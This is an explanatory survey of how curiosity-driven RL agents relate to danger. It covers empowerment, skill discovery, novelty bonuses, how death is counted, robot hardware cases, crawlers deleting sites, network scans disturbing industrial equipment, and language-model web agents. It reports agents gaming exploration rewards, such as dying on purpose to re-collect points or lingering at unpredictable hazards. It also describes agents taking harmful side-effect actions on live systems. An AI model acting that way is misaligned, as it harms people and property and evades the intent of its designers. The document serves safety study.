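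Empowerment also doesn't reflect harm that leaves the agent's options intact, such as a broken vase or an injured bystander. Gaining control over something dangerous can even raise empowerment. If a robot can reach eight states and then gains the ability to choose whether a gas burner is on in each, it can reach 16, so its empowerment rises by 1 bit.

Salge and colleagues see empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because it identifies good places to be once the agent knows how its surroundings work. They stress that they did not design it for exploration. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends empowerment to several agents at once. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a person's influence in the presence of a robot, which relates to proposals to use empowerment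 as a safeguard.

### Making difficulty the target

In skill discovery, an agent learns a collection of different behaviours without a task. At the start of each episode, it receives a random code, z, that determines which skill its policy performs. In one common method, a second network predicts the code from the states the agent visits, and the agent receives more reward when the prediction is right. With 16 equally likely codes, the highest possible score is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, reached when the network always predicts correctly.

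A robot can get that score by standing still in 16 recognisably different poses. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that the robot has no incentive to do anything harder. An earlier method rewarded the robot for changing its state as much as possible, but a robot arm could do this by waving about and ignoring the objects on the table.

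Park and colleagues measure how difficult a change from state s to state s′ is for the agent as −log p(s′ | s), where p is the probability of that change under the agent's current skills. A change that the skills produce half the time has a difficulty of 0.69, and one they produce once in a thousand times has a difficulty of 6.9. Each skill corresponds to a direction on an abstract map of states, and the agent gets more reward the further it moves in that direction. Difficult changes can cover more distance on the map, so they can bring more reward.

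For continuous states, the method measures a movement's difficulty by comparing it with the object's usual variation. Suppose a gripper's position normally varies by about 10 cm per step and a cup's by about 1 cm. If both move 20 cm further than expected, the gripper's movement has a difficulty of (20/10)² = 4 and the cup's has (20/1)² = 400. As the robot gets better at moving the cup, the cup's usual variation increases and the difficulty falls, so the robot has more to gain from something it can't yet do.

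The main experiments used a simulated robot arm. Park and colleagues' method was the only one of four that learned to move the object in all three single-object environments. They then put the arm in a kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave and lifting a kettle, and trained it to perform 16 skills over 40,000 episodes without telling it about the tasks. On average, its skills accomplished 10 of the 13 tasks, compared with 4, 2 and 0 for the three older methods. The difficulty measure was high for the sliding cabinet early in training and fell once the robot could open it. The robot then moved on to the kettle and the microwave.

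The result shows that an agent seeking difficulty can find useful behaviour that it would miss by seeking novelty in its own movements. But the kitchen had no penalty for spilling or breaking anything, so the result is little evidence of how safely the robot would learn. Skill discovery more generally is still in use, including on the real robot in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*.

"Difficult" in this method means rare given what the agent can currently do, not complicated, valuable or safe. A hazard that takes no skill, like rolling down the stairs, should lose most of its reward once the robot does it often, but tipping over a full kettle could keep earning a high reward until the robot learned to do it reliably. Park and colleagues note that the method favours large changes and may miss slow ones, so it might not register a pan gradually overheating.

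## Do explorers seek out danger or only fail to avoid it?

In 2018, Burda and colleagues noticed that their trained agents often stayed close to things that could kill them in Montezuma's Revenge. The section "Dancing with skulls" in their paper on random network distillation describes an agent that kept jumping over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and climbed on and off bridges that vanish. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game. This looks more like attraction than indifference, because an indifferent agent should meet a skull only about as often as one lies in its path.

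The researchers tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to achieve, so they are rarer in the agent's past experience than safer states. Random network distillation gives a larger reward for unfamiliar observations, so the agent would receive more reward beside the skull than on an empty platform.

They also plotted the bonus over a single episode, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. Four of the spikes they labelled coincide with losing a life and eight with narrowly escaping an enemy. Others coincide with passing a difficult obstacle or picking up an object, and a large spike occurs at the end, when the agent interacts with the torch. So both danger and harmless new things raised the bonus.

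This evidence is only suggestive, because Burda and colleagues did not count how often the agents approached hazards, and the plot covers one episode. The dancing agents were also rewarded with the game's score, and they settled into the pattern only after collecting all the points they could reliably get, so the score gave them little reason to keep away from the skull. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) found that an agent trained on the score alone did not learn to avoid monsters in Montezuma's Revenge, mostly because the game never deducts points. In Private Eye, which does deduct points, an agent trained with the same method learned to avoid the objects that triggered deductions. But a missing penalty explains why an agent would fail to avoid the skull, not why it would keep going back.

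The method's average score of 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge set a record in 2018 and exceeded the human average of 4,753. According to Yuan, its successor *Never Give Up* (2020) matched or beat it on six hard-exploration games. It still matters whether the explanation for the dancing is right, because that explanation would apply to any agent that earns a bonus for novelty.

### Does rarity make danger attractive?

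Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Dangerous states end quickly or are hard to stay in.
2. They therefore remain rare in the agent's data.
3. The bonus is higher for rare states.
4. The reward therefore favours dangerous states over safe ones.

Lava ends an episode at once, and a jump over a skull is over in a moment, but some dangerous states last much longer. A robot that falls into a pit may lie there until somebody fetches it, and every step it spends there counts as another visit. Suppose an agent falls into the same pit at step 20 in half of its 1,000 episodes, each 200 steps long. It spends 90,000 steps in the pit. If it spreads the other 110,000 steps evenly over 100 floor cells, it visits each cell about 1,100 times. A bonus of 1/√n would then be only about a ninth as large in the pit as in a floor cell.

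If the fall ends the episode instead, the pit is rarer, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the agent's 1,000 episodes still average 200 steps and half of them end in the pit. The agent has then visited the pit 500 times and each floor cell about 2,000 times, so the bonus for the pit is about twice the bonus for a floor cell. The agent can also collect the pit's bonus only once per episode.

How rare death is in the data depends on how easy it is to die. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) trained an agent on a series of skills in Montezuma's Revenge, and the first skill it learned was to lose all its lives, because random play loses them easily. Surviving next to a skull is much harder, because the agent has to time its jumps and can't get much practice at this until it is already good at it. The rarity argument therefore applies better to narrow escapes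 than to death itself.

The same distinction appears in *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), which proposes rewarding an agent for reaching states that a random policy would rarely reach. The paper describes this as encouraging the agent to "do hard things", and says it is likely to work less well on tasks that require irreversible steps. An irreversible step can be easy, such as knocking a vase off a table, and a reward for difficulty gives the agent no particular reason to take it.

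The bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, even though it had died often before. One possible reason is that random network distillation scores the whole image, so dying in a room the agent has rarely reached produces an unfamiliar image even after deaths in the first room have become familiar.

The bonus is larger in rare states by design, but it should also shrink as the agent returns to them. Yet Burda and colleagues describe a pattern that the agent settled into. They divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's total intrinsic reward varies, so small differences could still influence the agent after the raw bonus has shrunk. The hazards also move, so a skull, a set of lasers and a jumping character can produce many slightly different images, and the predictor may take a long time to learn them all.

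*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) makes the more general point that regions where observations vary a lot reliably produce both novelty and prediction error. A hazard that moves unpredictably could therefore remain attractive to an explorer long after it has stopped being rare.

Better training wouldn't necessarily solve this. Viteri and colleagues imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off the machine's display, or keep the display on and watch random digits and colours whose odds it already knows. They prove that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises their count-based bonus chooses the display, because it produces a greater variety of observations. By contrast, if an agent assigns a probability to each of a finite number of possible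 worlds, its total information gain always favours the more informative policy, as long as later gains count as much as earlier ones.

*Never Give Up* stops the bonus from fading. Its agent remembers the states it has met in the current episode and receives a bonus for reaching states that differ from them. A second factor, based on the agent's whole lifetime, can increase this bonus, but its effect disappears over time. An episode can contain at most one "game over", so a fatal state always counts as new under the per-episode bonus.

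The final step, that the reward favours dangerous states over safe ones, doesn't follow from rarity alone, because a rare harmless state gets just as much reward, as the torch did. Burda and colleagues also trained an agent in Montezuma's Revenge by rewarding it for errors in predicting the next observation. It ended up moving back and forth across a harmless boundary between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random and the agent could never predict which side it would be on.

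Dangerous states may still be over-represented among those the agent has rarely visited late in training. The agent can return to a harmless new place repeatedly, so the bonus there soon runs out. In a dangerous place, a mistake ends the visit, so the agent gains experience more slowly and the bonus lasts longer. This would explain why the dancing began only after the agent had exhausted the easier rewards, although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

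### What does death cost the agent?

An agent that approaches a hazard for a high bonus may die and lose future bonuses, so the high bonus alone doesn't determine whether it should go there. How much it loses by dying depends on whether its designers use an episodic or a non-episodic return. An episodic return counts only the intrinsic reward the agent can earn before the episode ends, while a non-episodic return also counts what it will earn in later episodes, after it has died.

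Suppose an agent has 100 steps left after its next move. It receives a reward of 0.01 for each step in a safe state. Its next move could instead take it onto a ledge, where it would receive a one-time reward of 0.2 and have a 0.5 chance of a fatal fall. If it survives, it goes back to receiving 0.01 per step.

- **The count ends at death.** The ledge is worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.7, and staying is worth 0.01 + 1.00 = 1.01. The agent stays.
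- **The count carries on after death.** If the agent continues to earn 0.01 per step after a restart, the ledge is worth 0.2 + 1.00 = 1.2. Staying is still worth 1.01, so the agent steps onto the ledge.

In the second case, the agent's calculation leaves out the chance of falling, so the agent would step onto the ledge even if it were certain to fall.

The general rule is that the agent takes the risk when

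extra bonus > chance of death × (future reward if it lives − future reward if it dies).

In the example, the extra bonus is 0.19. With an episodic return, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (1.00 − 0) = 0.5, which is more than 0.19, so the agent avoids the ledge. But this protection weakens as the agent has less future bonus to lose. The same agent should step onto the ledge when it has fewer than 38 steps left. It should also do so with 100 steps left if the safe states have become so familiar that each gives a bonus of only 0.001, because the ledge is then worth 0.25 and staying is worth about 0.10.

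Burda and colleagues argue for the non-episodic version with the example of Alice, a video game player attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. She will probably get a "game over", but the room would satisfy her curiosity. If her future reward became zero whenever the game ended, she might be too cautious to try. The real consequence of failing is that she has to replay the familiar early part of the game.

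In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained only on the novelty bonus found more rooms with non-episodic returns than with episodic ones, and one non-episodic run reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The advantage was smaller when the agents also received the game's score. The comparison covers rooms and scores, not deaths, so it doesn't show that the more successful explorers died more often. But it gives designers who want better exploration a reason to choose non-episodic returns, which penalize death less.

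Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study of curiosity that telling an agent when an episode has ended can reveal information about the task. An agent that earns +1 for every step it stays alive can get a high score in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, without any other reward. If the reward for each step is negative, the agent should end the episode as quickly as possible. When an agent's return counts only the rewards until the episode ends, it can therefore learn to avoid death or seek it, depending on whether those rewards are positive or negative.

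An agent that counts rewards beyond the end of an episode may have a reason to die on purpose. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues count the game's score only within each episode, because otherwise an agent could collect points near the start, deliberately get a "game over", and repeat this indefinitely. A lifelong novelty bonus would resist that strategy because revisiting the same places would soon stop earning it. A bonus that resets every episode could bring the problem back if the agent also counted rewards beyond death.

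### When death becomes boring

In many games, life after a restart is less rewarding than life before it, contrary to what the ledge example assumed. The large-scale study trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with no score and no signal that an episode had ended. Death was "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents did avoid dying, because it took them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

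In Breakout, for example, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball destroys them, so the agent's predictions get worse and its reward rises. Running out of lives restores the original wall, which the agent can easily predict. The agent therefore has a reason to keep playing, even though it gets no penalty for losing. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that the emulator stopped working properly.

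The same thing happens on the ledge if the starting area is dull. Suppose the agent would earn only 0.002 per step after a restart, or 0.2 over 100 steps. The ledge is then worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1.01 the agent would earn by staying where it is. The agent should therefore stay and avoid the fall, even though its count carries on after death.

Both observations can be true, even though this one seems to contradict the behavior of the dancing agents. An agent that jumps over a skull collects the bonus without being sent back to the start, so it may avoid death while staying close to danger. This caution is fragile because it depends on the agent's skill, and one mistimed jump is enough to kill the agent.

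Whether an agent seeks out danger also depends on where it restarts. If a game generated a new level after every death, dying might be the quickest way to find something new. The future reward after death could then exceed the reward from staying alive, so the agent would have a reason to die even if the hazard itself gave no bonus. A restart also becomes boring only once the agent has experienced it often enough to predict it, so boredom doesn't protect the agent from the first few deaths.

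Even being sent back to a familiar place doesn't deter every kind of curious agent. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents in randomly generated networks of 100 states. Some networks contained a "sink", a group of states that was easy to enter from elsewhere, which the paper compares to the starting point a video game player returns to after dying. Each test lasted 2,000 steps, and the paper averaged the results over 50 networks.

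Agents with a novelty reward discovered new states fastest in the networks with sinks, because they favoured places they had rarely visited. Agents rewarded for surprise or information gain kept ending up in the sink. These rewards depend on the action as well as the destination, so an untried action can look promising even if it leads somewhere familiar. The networks had 50 extra connections into the sink, and each gave these agents another action to try. For the same reason, a robot that already knows the foot of the stairs might still try stepping off the landing at every point along its edge.

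Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, conclude that curiosity "can't ensure safety" when an agent avoids death only because restarting is boring. That seems right. In games, agents can learn to avoid death without a penalty, but they did so under favorable conditions: unlimited restarts, a familiar starting point, and more interesting things for players who survive.

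### Information and control in the same world

The grid world of Mantiuk and colleagues at the University of Tübingen allows a closer comparison because it contains both unpredictability, from slippery ice, and death, from lava. The agent starts in the upper right corner and has to pass through a gap between walls and lava to leave. It can reach a larger area to the lower right by a short route over the ice or a longer route on solid floor.

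The simpler of their two agents observes only its position and the direction it faces, so nothing it observes marks a cell as lava or ice. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. It estimates from experience where each action leads, then chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward.

An agent rewarded only for information gain explored thoroughly but often died, and one rewarded only for empowerment stayed at its starting point. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the environment and avoided the ice once it had learned that it had little control there. It made more discoveries per death than agents with either curiosity reward alone.

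The sizes of the rewards help explain why the sum worked. On open floor, three actions with three different results give the agent log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits of empowerment. In the earlier example, another slip on familiar ice gave it about 0.0016 bits of information. If being on the ice reduces the agent's empowerment by even 1%, it loses about ten times as much as it gains. An action it has never tried can change its predictions much more, so it is still drawn to unexplored floor.

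The researchers repeated the comparison with DreamerV3, an agent that learns its own compressed description of the world from images, and ran it for a million steps instead of 10,000. With empowerment alone, the agent explored the corner room but couldn't get through the gap. Combining empowerment with information gain had a weaker effect than before, but in the same direction.

When the novelty agent learned its own description of the grid, it could then earn rewards as that description shifted during training, without finding anything new. In a separate world with randomly moving walls and nothing harmful, the information-gain agent kept watching the walls and rarely reached the goal. This is good evidence that it was attracted to unpredictability.

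These additional tests used four kinds of world, each harmful or harmless and predictable or random. After exploring without a task, the agents received a task reward in a new layout. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable worlds, empowerment did better in random ones, and the combined rewards generally matched or beat the separate ones. Agents rewarded for empowerment stayed far from walls and lava in predictable worlds, but in random worlds they kept moving to preserve their influence over what happened next.

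The study shows that information gain attracted the agent to ice near lava, but not that it attracts agents to danger in general. If the ice had been in a padded room away from the lava, the same attraction might have kept the agent safe. Gruaz and colleagues also found that agents rewarded for surprise tended to stay in a randomly behaving room even after they had learned enough about it, while information-gain agents were less sensitive to the randomness. The agent's attraction to the ice may therefore depend both on the principle of seeking information gain and on how the agent calculates it.

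### What decides between attraction, indifference and avoidance

Designers can change an agent's response to death without changing the hazard or the rest of the environment. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) demonstrates this in a 5 by 5 grid with an unreliable food source in each of two opposite corners. The agent loses one unit of energy at every step and dies when it runs out.

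One of their agents uses active inference, a theory of behaviour in which an agent tries to avoid uncertainty and outcomes it does not prefer. It is not fully objective-agnostic, because the designers specify that having no energy is undesirable. The agent adds up expected penalties over time, and the designers must choose a penalty for reaching the end. When they set it to zero, dying stopped the penalties from adding up, and over a wide range of settings the agent was "rewarded for starving". A penalty of about 1,382, which matched the preference they had specified, made the agent live much longer but explore much less of the grid. With an intermediate penalty of 100, it both survived and explored.

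Another agent in the same experiment follows the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety in its future actions and, in the general version, in the states that follow. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) explains that such an agent avoids death because a dead agent has only one action available forever and so can earn no more reward. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, the agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, more often than the active-inference agent did at any setting they tried. When its energy was low, it headed more directly for food.

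This is the best evidence here that an agent can avoid death while still exploring. However, the researchers gave the agent the rules of the grid, including that running out of energy is permanent. An agent that has to discover this for itself may die in the process.

An agent is most likely to seek out a hazard when the hazard keeps giving more reward than its surroundings and the agent loses little future reward by dying. A hazard can stay rewarding because the agent struggles to stay near it, can't predict it, or still has untried actions there. The agent loses little by dying if rewards continue after a restart, if little time remains, or if the safe parts of the world no longer give reward. It may even seek death itself if dying leads to new places or ends negative rewards.

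An agent is indifferent to a hazard when the hazard is as familiar and predictable as its surroundings and harm doesn't affect how much reward the agent can get later. An agent with a simple visit-count bonus and a non-episodic return comes close to this indifference if restarting is no less rewarding than carrying on. It then enters the hazard as often as it would any other state with the same history.

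An agent avoids danger only if being harmed would make it lose something and it can predict that loss. For example, death may end a stream of positive rewards, return the agent to a dull starting point, or leave it with no control. The agent still has no incentive to avoid breaking a vase or hurting a bystander if doing so doesn't change its own future rewards.

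## What harm has happened on robots and live computer systems?

Few published accounts describe exploring agents harming real machines, mainly because laboratories rarely let them explore freely on hardware. Researchers usually run the exploration in simulation and move only the finished policy to a robot. When they do explore on hardware, they tend to restrict the robot's actions beforehand. Some breakages may also go unreported, since few papers are about them.

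Most of the actual harm described below came from web crawlers and network scanners, which are fixed programs written to visit everything. They don't learn or receive rewards. These cases show what can happen when a program goes through a live system without checking whether its actions cause harm, but they don't show whether a learning agent would come to prefer dangerous states.

### A curious humanoid

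The best hardware evidence of attraction comes from the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* (2014), Frank, Leitner and colleagues rewarded an agent for information gain while it controlled the real robot. Earlier curious robots had very simple bodies or chose from simplified or ready-made movements.

Cables move the iCub robot's shoulder joints, and the cables' lengths rule out some poses. Frank and colleagues warn that unless a controller deliberately avoids both those poses and collisions between the robot's own parts, it "can and will break the iCub's cables", so they put a protective layer between the agent and the motors. The agent chose a target pose, and the layer moved the robot towards that pose while calculating imaginary forces that pushed the robot away from collisions and the limits of its joints and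 cables.

In the first experiment, the agent controlled three shoulder joints and the elbow of one arm. It could choose among 1,296 movements between 81 poses, and it made 4,000 of them. It calculated the information gain by counting where each movement had ended up. The paper's worked examples show how the reward fades for three kinds of movement:

| Where the arm ends up | First try | Second try | Third try |
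|---|---|---|---|
| The intended pose | 0.0201 | 0.0095 | 0.0052 |
| The same unintended pose every time | 0.0487 | 0.0196 | 0.0103 |
| A different unintended pose each time | 0.0487 | 0.0345 | 0.0283 |

By the third try, a movement that always stops short in the same place is worth twice as much as one that works, and an unpredictable movement is worth more than five times as much. On the robot, the agent tried the few movements that ran into the shoulder's cable limits far more often than the rest. Some of these were also unpredictable, even though nothing around the robot was moving, because a light, cable-driven arm doesn't repeat its movements exactly.

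In the second experiment, three agents controlled the torso and two arms of a robot at a work table for about two days. None of them could observe what the others were doing. When the torso leaned forward, the table would stop an arm movement that had worked before, so the same movement kept producing different results for the agent controlling that arm. The robot began to touch the table frequently. Its attention alternated between the table and the limits of its own arms as the rewards for each faded.

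Failed movements attracted the agent to the robot's limits, and the protective layer made those failures repeatable by stopping the arm before anything broke. Without that layer, the agent would presumably have had the same reason to push against the limits until a cable snapped. Even then it might not have stopped, since many familiar movements would have ended in new places and earned fresh rewards.

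Frank and colleagues point out that if a task reward replaces the curiosity reward, the same record of failed movements that attracted the robot to unpredictable regions leads the planner to avoid them. The robot is then at risk mostly while it collects that record.

### Wear, force and gentleness

Damage can also build up slowly. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) says that learning by trial and error often causes considerable wear to robots and their surroundings because it takes many attempts. The researchers worked with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that wears easily because tendons move its joints.

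They measured impact as the increase in force on a fingertip from one time step to the next. If m is the impact in newtons, the penalty for each finger is

m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2))).

An impact of 1 newton incurs a penalty of about 0.12, while an impact of 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, incurs about 4.99. The robot can therefore touch things lightly with almost no penalty. Huang and colleagues chose the penalty curve by hand because they did not have enough data to estimate the probability of damage, which the curve would ideally reflect.

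They first tested a simulated hand with a block and no task. When the only reward was for surprising movements, the largest impact in each run was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. They concluded that this kind of curiosity was not practical on a real robot if it or the objects around it wore easily. Adding the force penalty reduced the largest impacts to between 0 and 5 newtons, but the hand then mostly explored unusual poses and touched the block less.

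To encourage gentle contact, Huang and colleagues rewarded the agent when it incorrectly predicted the penalty for an action, but only where the penalty was small. Where the penalty was large, this reward faded and the penalty outweighed it. The simulated hand then touched the block more often while keeping the impacts low.

Curiosity also solved a problem that the penalty created. When the hand had to press the block with more than 5 newtons of force, an agent trained with both the task reward and the penalty learned to avoid all contact, because it received the penalty before it completed the task. Adding curiosity about the penalty let it learn to press gradually. In a harder version, the block "broke" if any impact exceeded 3 newtons. Agents with only the task reward broke it a few times and then stopped touching it.

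The researchers repeated the two pressing tasks on a real robot hand, using a foam block fitted with a force sensor. Only the agent that was curious about the penalty learned both tasks effectively. An agent that moved at random, and others that used the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues, often hit the block with more than 5 newtons of force. This confirms that poorly directed exploration can cause hard impacts on real hardware. However, the researchers ran the comparison without a task only in simulation, and the real hand practised for 25,000 steps, compared with hundreds of thousands in simulation.

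### Four-legged robots

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, the skill-discovery paper mentioned earlier, reports roughly five hours of data from a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. Its method, URSA, counted only upright postures as safe, to prevent damaging falls.

URSA applies this definition in two ways. It never saves an unsafe posture as a skill to practise, and it gives safety a weight, w, between 0 and 1. The policy's score is, in outline,

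(1 − w) × (speed and variety) − w × (expected cost of unsafe states).

When w reaches 1, only safety counts. The robot can still fall while learning because the limit applies to its expected total cost over time, as in other methods that explore under a cost limit, and the robot has to learn to predict that cost.

URSA is only partly an example of exploration without an objective, because the robot also earned a reward for moving forward steadily. People had to bring it back whenever it left the training area. The varied skills also had a safety benefit. When the researchers made joints or whole legs fail, the robot could search its collection for a way of walking that still worked, and it outperformed the comparison method in three of five real-world tests.

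A newer method, FB-MEBE, explores only in simulation. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) used it in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* to train a simulated Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, to cover as wide a range of behaviour as possible. The method favours rare states as its next targets.

For walking, the method spread its exploration over forward and sideways velocities. A robot can reach high velocities by falling over, and because high velocities are rare, the method would tend to choose falls as targets. Hu and colleagues discarded any state in which the robot tilted by more than 21.5 degrees. They said they did so because falls provide little information about walking, but the filter also illustrates how a coverage measure can favour harmful states without anyone intending it. They kept the tilted states when they wanted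 the robot to explore different orientations.

The policies also needed a "behaviour regulariser", an extra reward for natural movement, because the simulated robot otherwise dragged its feet too badly for a smooth transfer to a real robot. But adding the regulariser to a simpler exploration method made exploration worse, probably because the robot could score well by standing still. Huang and colleagues' robot hand similarly avoided all contact when given a force penalty. In both cases, the restraint on its own encouraged the robot to do very little, so the researchers had to combine it with a stronger reason to explore.

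The real Go2 followed joystick commands stably without further training. The robot did not explore on its own, so this is evidence that the finished policy was usable, not that the exploration was safe. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still occasionally explores extreme states that are irrelevant to later tasks.

### Crawlers that followed every link

Search engines build their indexes with web crawlers, which download a page and follow each link on it to find more pages. This is normally harmless because, by convention, following a link should only read information and not change it, but some websites have broken that convention.

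Adam Langley, who worked at Google, described one case on his blog, ImperialViolet (2005). An early wiki-like website had a link labelled "Delete this page" at the bottom of every page. Google's crawler followed the links and erased the site. The owner emailed Google to ask for his website back, and Langley believed the company had recovered the pages from its crawl data. Langley was recalling the story from memory, and he didn't name the site or give a date.

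Langley complained that designers had responded to such accidents by hiding their delete links behind login pages. That failed when automated tools began following links behind the login pages too. "The Spider of Doom", a 2006 story on the software-blunder site The Daily WTF, describes another way a login check can fail. Six days after a large government website went live, all its content disappeared. The developer, Josh Breckman, traced the deletions to an address belonging to Google's crawler.

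Somebody had copied text from one page to another and accidentally included an edit link. The site was supposed to block visitors who had not logged in, but it relied on cookies and JavaScript, which the crawler didn't use. The crawler got past the check and followed every link it found, including those for deleting pages. Breckman had to restore the site from a fairly old backup. The story explains the failure in convincing detail, but it is difficult to verify because it doesn't identify the website or include a server log.

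The third case has better evidence. In *Mythweb...beware the googlebot*, a thread on a Linux forum, QuimaxW (2009) reported that Google's crawler had deleted every television recording on a home server. The post includes a server log entry from 25 January 2009, in which a visitor identifying itself as Googlebot requests an address containing "delete=yes". Another forum member suggested that the visitor might have been someone else using Googlebot's name. A third looked up the visitor's IP address and found that it belonged to googlebot.com, and the owner found copies of the server's pages in Google's search results.

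The log line shows only one deletion, so the only evidence that the crawler deleted everything is the owner's account. He also said the crawler had ruined the database of scheduled recordings. He had not yet protected the server with a password, and he thought Google had found it through a link in his forum profile.

These crawlers did not take harm into account, and the damage was so complete because they followed every link. If a server holds 200 recordings, each with its own delete link, a visitor who follows 1% of the links at random will delete about two recordings, while a crawler that follows them all will delete all 200. A learned explorer rewarded for coverage would have the same problem if it treated each link as a new place to visit.

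### Scans that disturbed machines

A program can also do harm just by checking what is on a network. In a "ping sweep", a computer sends a short message to every address on the network to see which devices answer. Ping sweeps are routine on office networks, but the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two that went wrong on industrial networks.

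In one case, during a sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm whose controller had been on standby became active and swung 180 degrees. In the other, a sweep to inventory the devices at a computer chip factory froze a control system, which destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. NIST classifies both as accidents without malicious intent.

NIST took the cases from Duggan (2005), *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, so the two documents count as one source. Duggan adds that a person was in the room with the arm, but out of its reach. He presents the cases as real but gives no site names, dates or references.

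The explanation is still plausible. Duggan points out that industrial controllers often have old, slow processors and run on slow networks, so a burst of messages can overwhelm them. Their software may also contain bugs that nobody notices until a scanner sends something unusual. A better-documented failure at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 2006 supports part of this explanation. Two water pumps failed after their controllers stopped responding, and the operators had to shut down a reactor by hand. Later tests found that too much network traffic made the controllers crash, although NIST doesn't attribute that traffic to a scan.

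In SecurityWeek's *Real-World ICS Security Tales From the Trenches*, Brian Proctor, the founder of a security company, recalls a colleague who insisted on scanning a power plant's turbine networks for security weaknesses. Two minutes and 11 seconds later, both turbines stopped. Proctor doesn't name the plant, and the article offers no independent confirmation.

These cases suggest that an agent can cause harm even when it is only gathering information. An agent on a network can often learn about a device only by sending it a message, which is itself an action. An agent rewarded for gaining information would have reason to send many messages, especially to devices whose responses it couldn't predict. But active probing was often unnecessary, because people could have obtained most of the same information without disturbing the equipment. Duggan recommends reading the records that network equipment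 already keeps, tracing the cables by hand, listening to existing traffic, or scanning a duplicate system.

### Language-model agents on live websites

Language-model agents now also explore websites, taking actions such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. A brief search of research papers found no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of such an agent making a harmful change while exploring a live website or device without a set task. The search did not cover news reports or company records, so it may have missed cases.

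*SkillWeaver* (2025) presents agents that explore websites to discover reusable skills. During tests on live sites, the researchers noticed that the agents could generate harmful actions, so they checked every action by hand before it ran. They also told the agents to avoid actions with possible side effects, such as creating accounts or contacting people, when exploring live sites. The manual checks could have stopped a harmful action before it changed anything, so the lack of reported accidents is weak evidence that the agents would have been safe unsupervised.

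Unlike a crawler, a language model can read the words "Delete this page" and may predict what the link does, but it has to get this right for every button. *WebGuard* (2025) warns that agents lack the real-life experience people use to anticipate consequences, and that they sometimes click on the wrong thing. One of its examples of a risky action is scheduling a test drive, which leaves the website intact but involves a real business. The paper provides a dataset for training and testing systems that predict the effects of an agent's actions, and argues that safety research has fallen behind work on autonomous exploration.

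*WebOperator* (2025) builds some caution into the search. Its agent has a task but explores different ways to complete it, trying reversible actions first and leaving potentially destructive ones until later. It identifies destructive actions from what the page displays, so it could miss one behind a harmless-looking button. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which trains language-model agents to explore more effectively, recommends outside controls: limited permissions, monitoring, restricted environments, and human oversight of high-stakes actions.

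Shallow exploration may offer some protection by accident. To cover 136 real websites in limited time, *WebNavigator* (2026) explored them to a depth of only one, compared with three on the five sites of a controlled test environment. A shallower depth should reduce the number of pages an agent can change, but it wouldn't have protected Langley's wiki from losing pages, because every page there had its own delete link.

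## Can an agent try everything and survive?

An agent that keeps trying everything will almost certainly destroy itself if one of the things it tries carries at least some fixed risk of destruction every time. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent has to explore this way if it must eventually do well in every possible environment. Unlike a web crawler, which finishes once it has followed every link, such an agent never finishes exploring. Given one further assumption, it ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

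The theorem is about agents that receive a reward and run forever, so only part of it applies to objective-agnostic explorers.

### What it means to do well eventually

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that runs forever and is never reset. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1. The value of its policy is a weighted average of all future rewards, usually with more weight on sooner ones. A value of 1 means the agent receives the maximum reward at every step from now on.

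The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, and its rules may change over time. In one of the paper's examples, the agent receives a reward only when it correctly states whether the current step number is prime.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero with probability 1. Suppose one slot machine pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the worse machine must fall to zero. A weakly optimal agent may return to it in occasional bursts, as long as these make up a share of its choices that shrinks to zero.

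The best possible value is measured from the agent's current situation. A robot at the bottom of a pit therefore counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. This makes asymptotic optimality a modest standard, because it ignores the value the robot lost by falling in.

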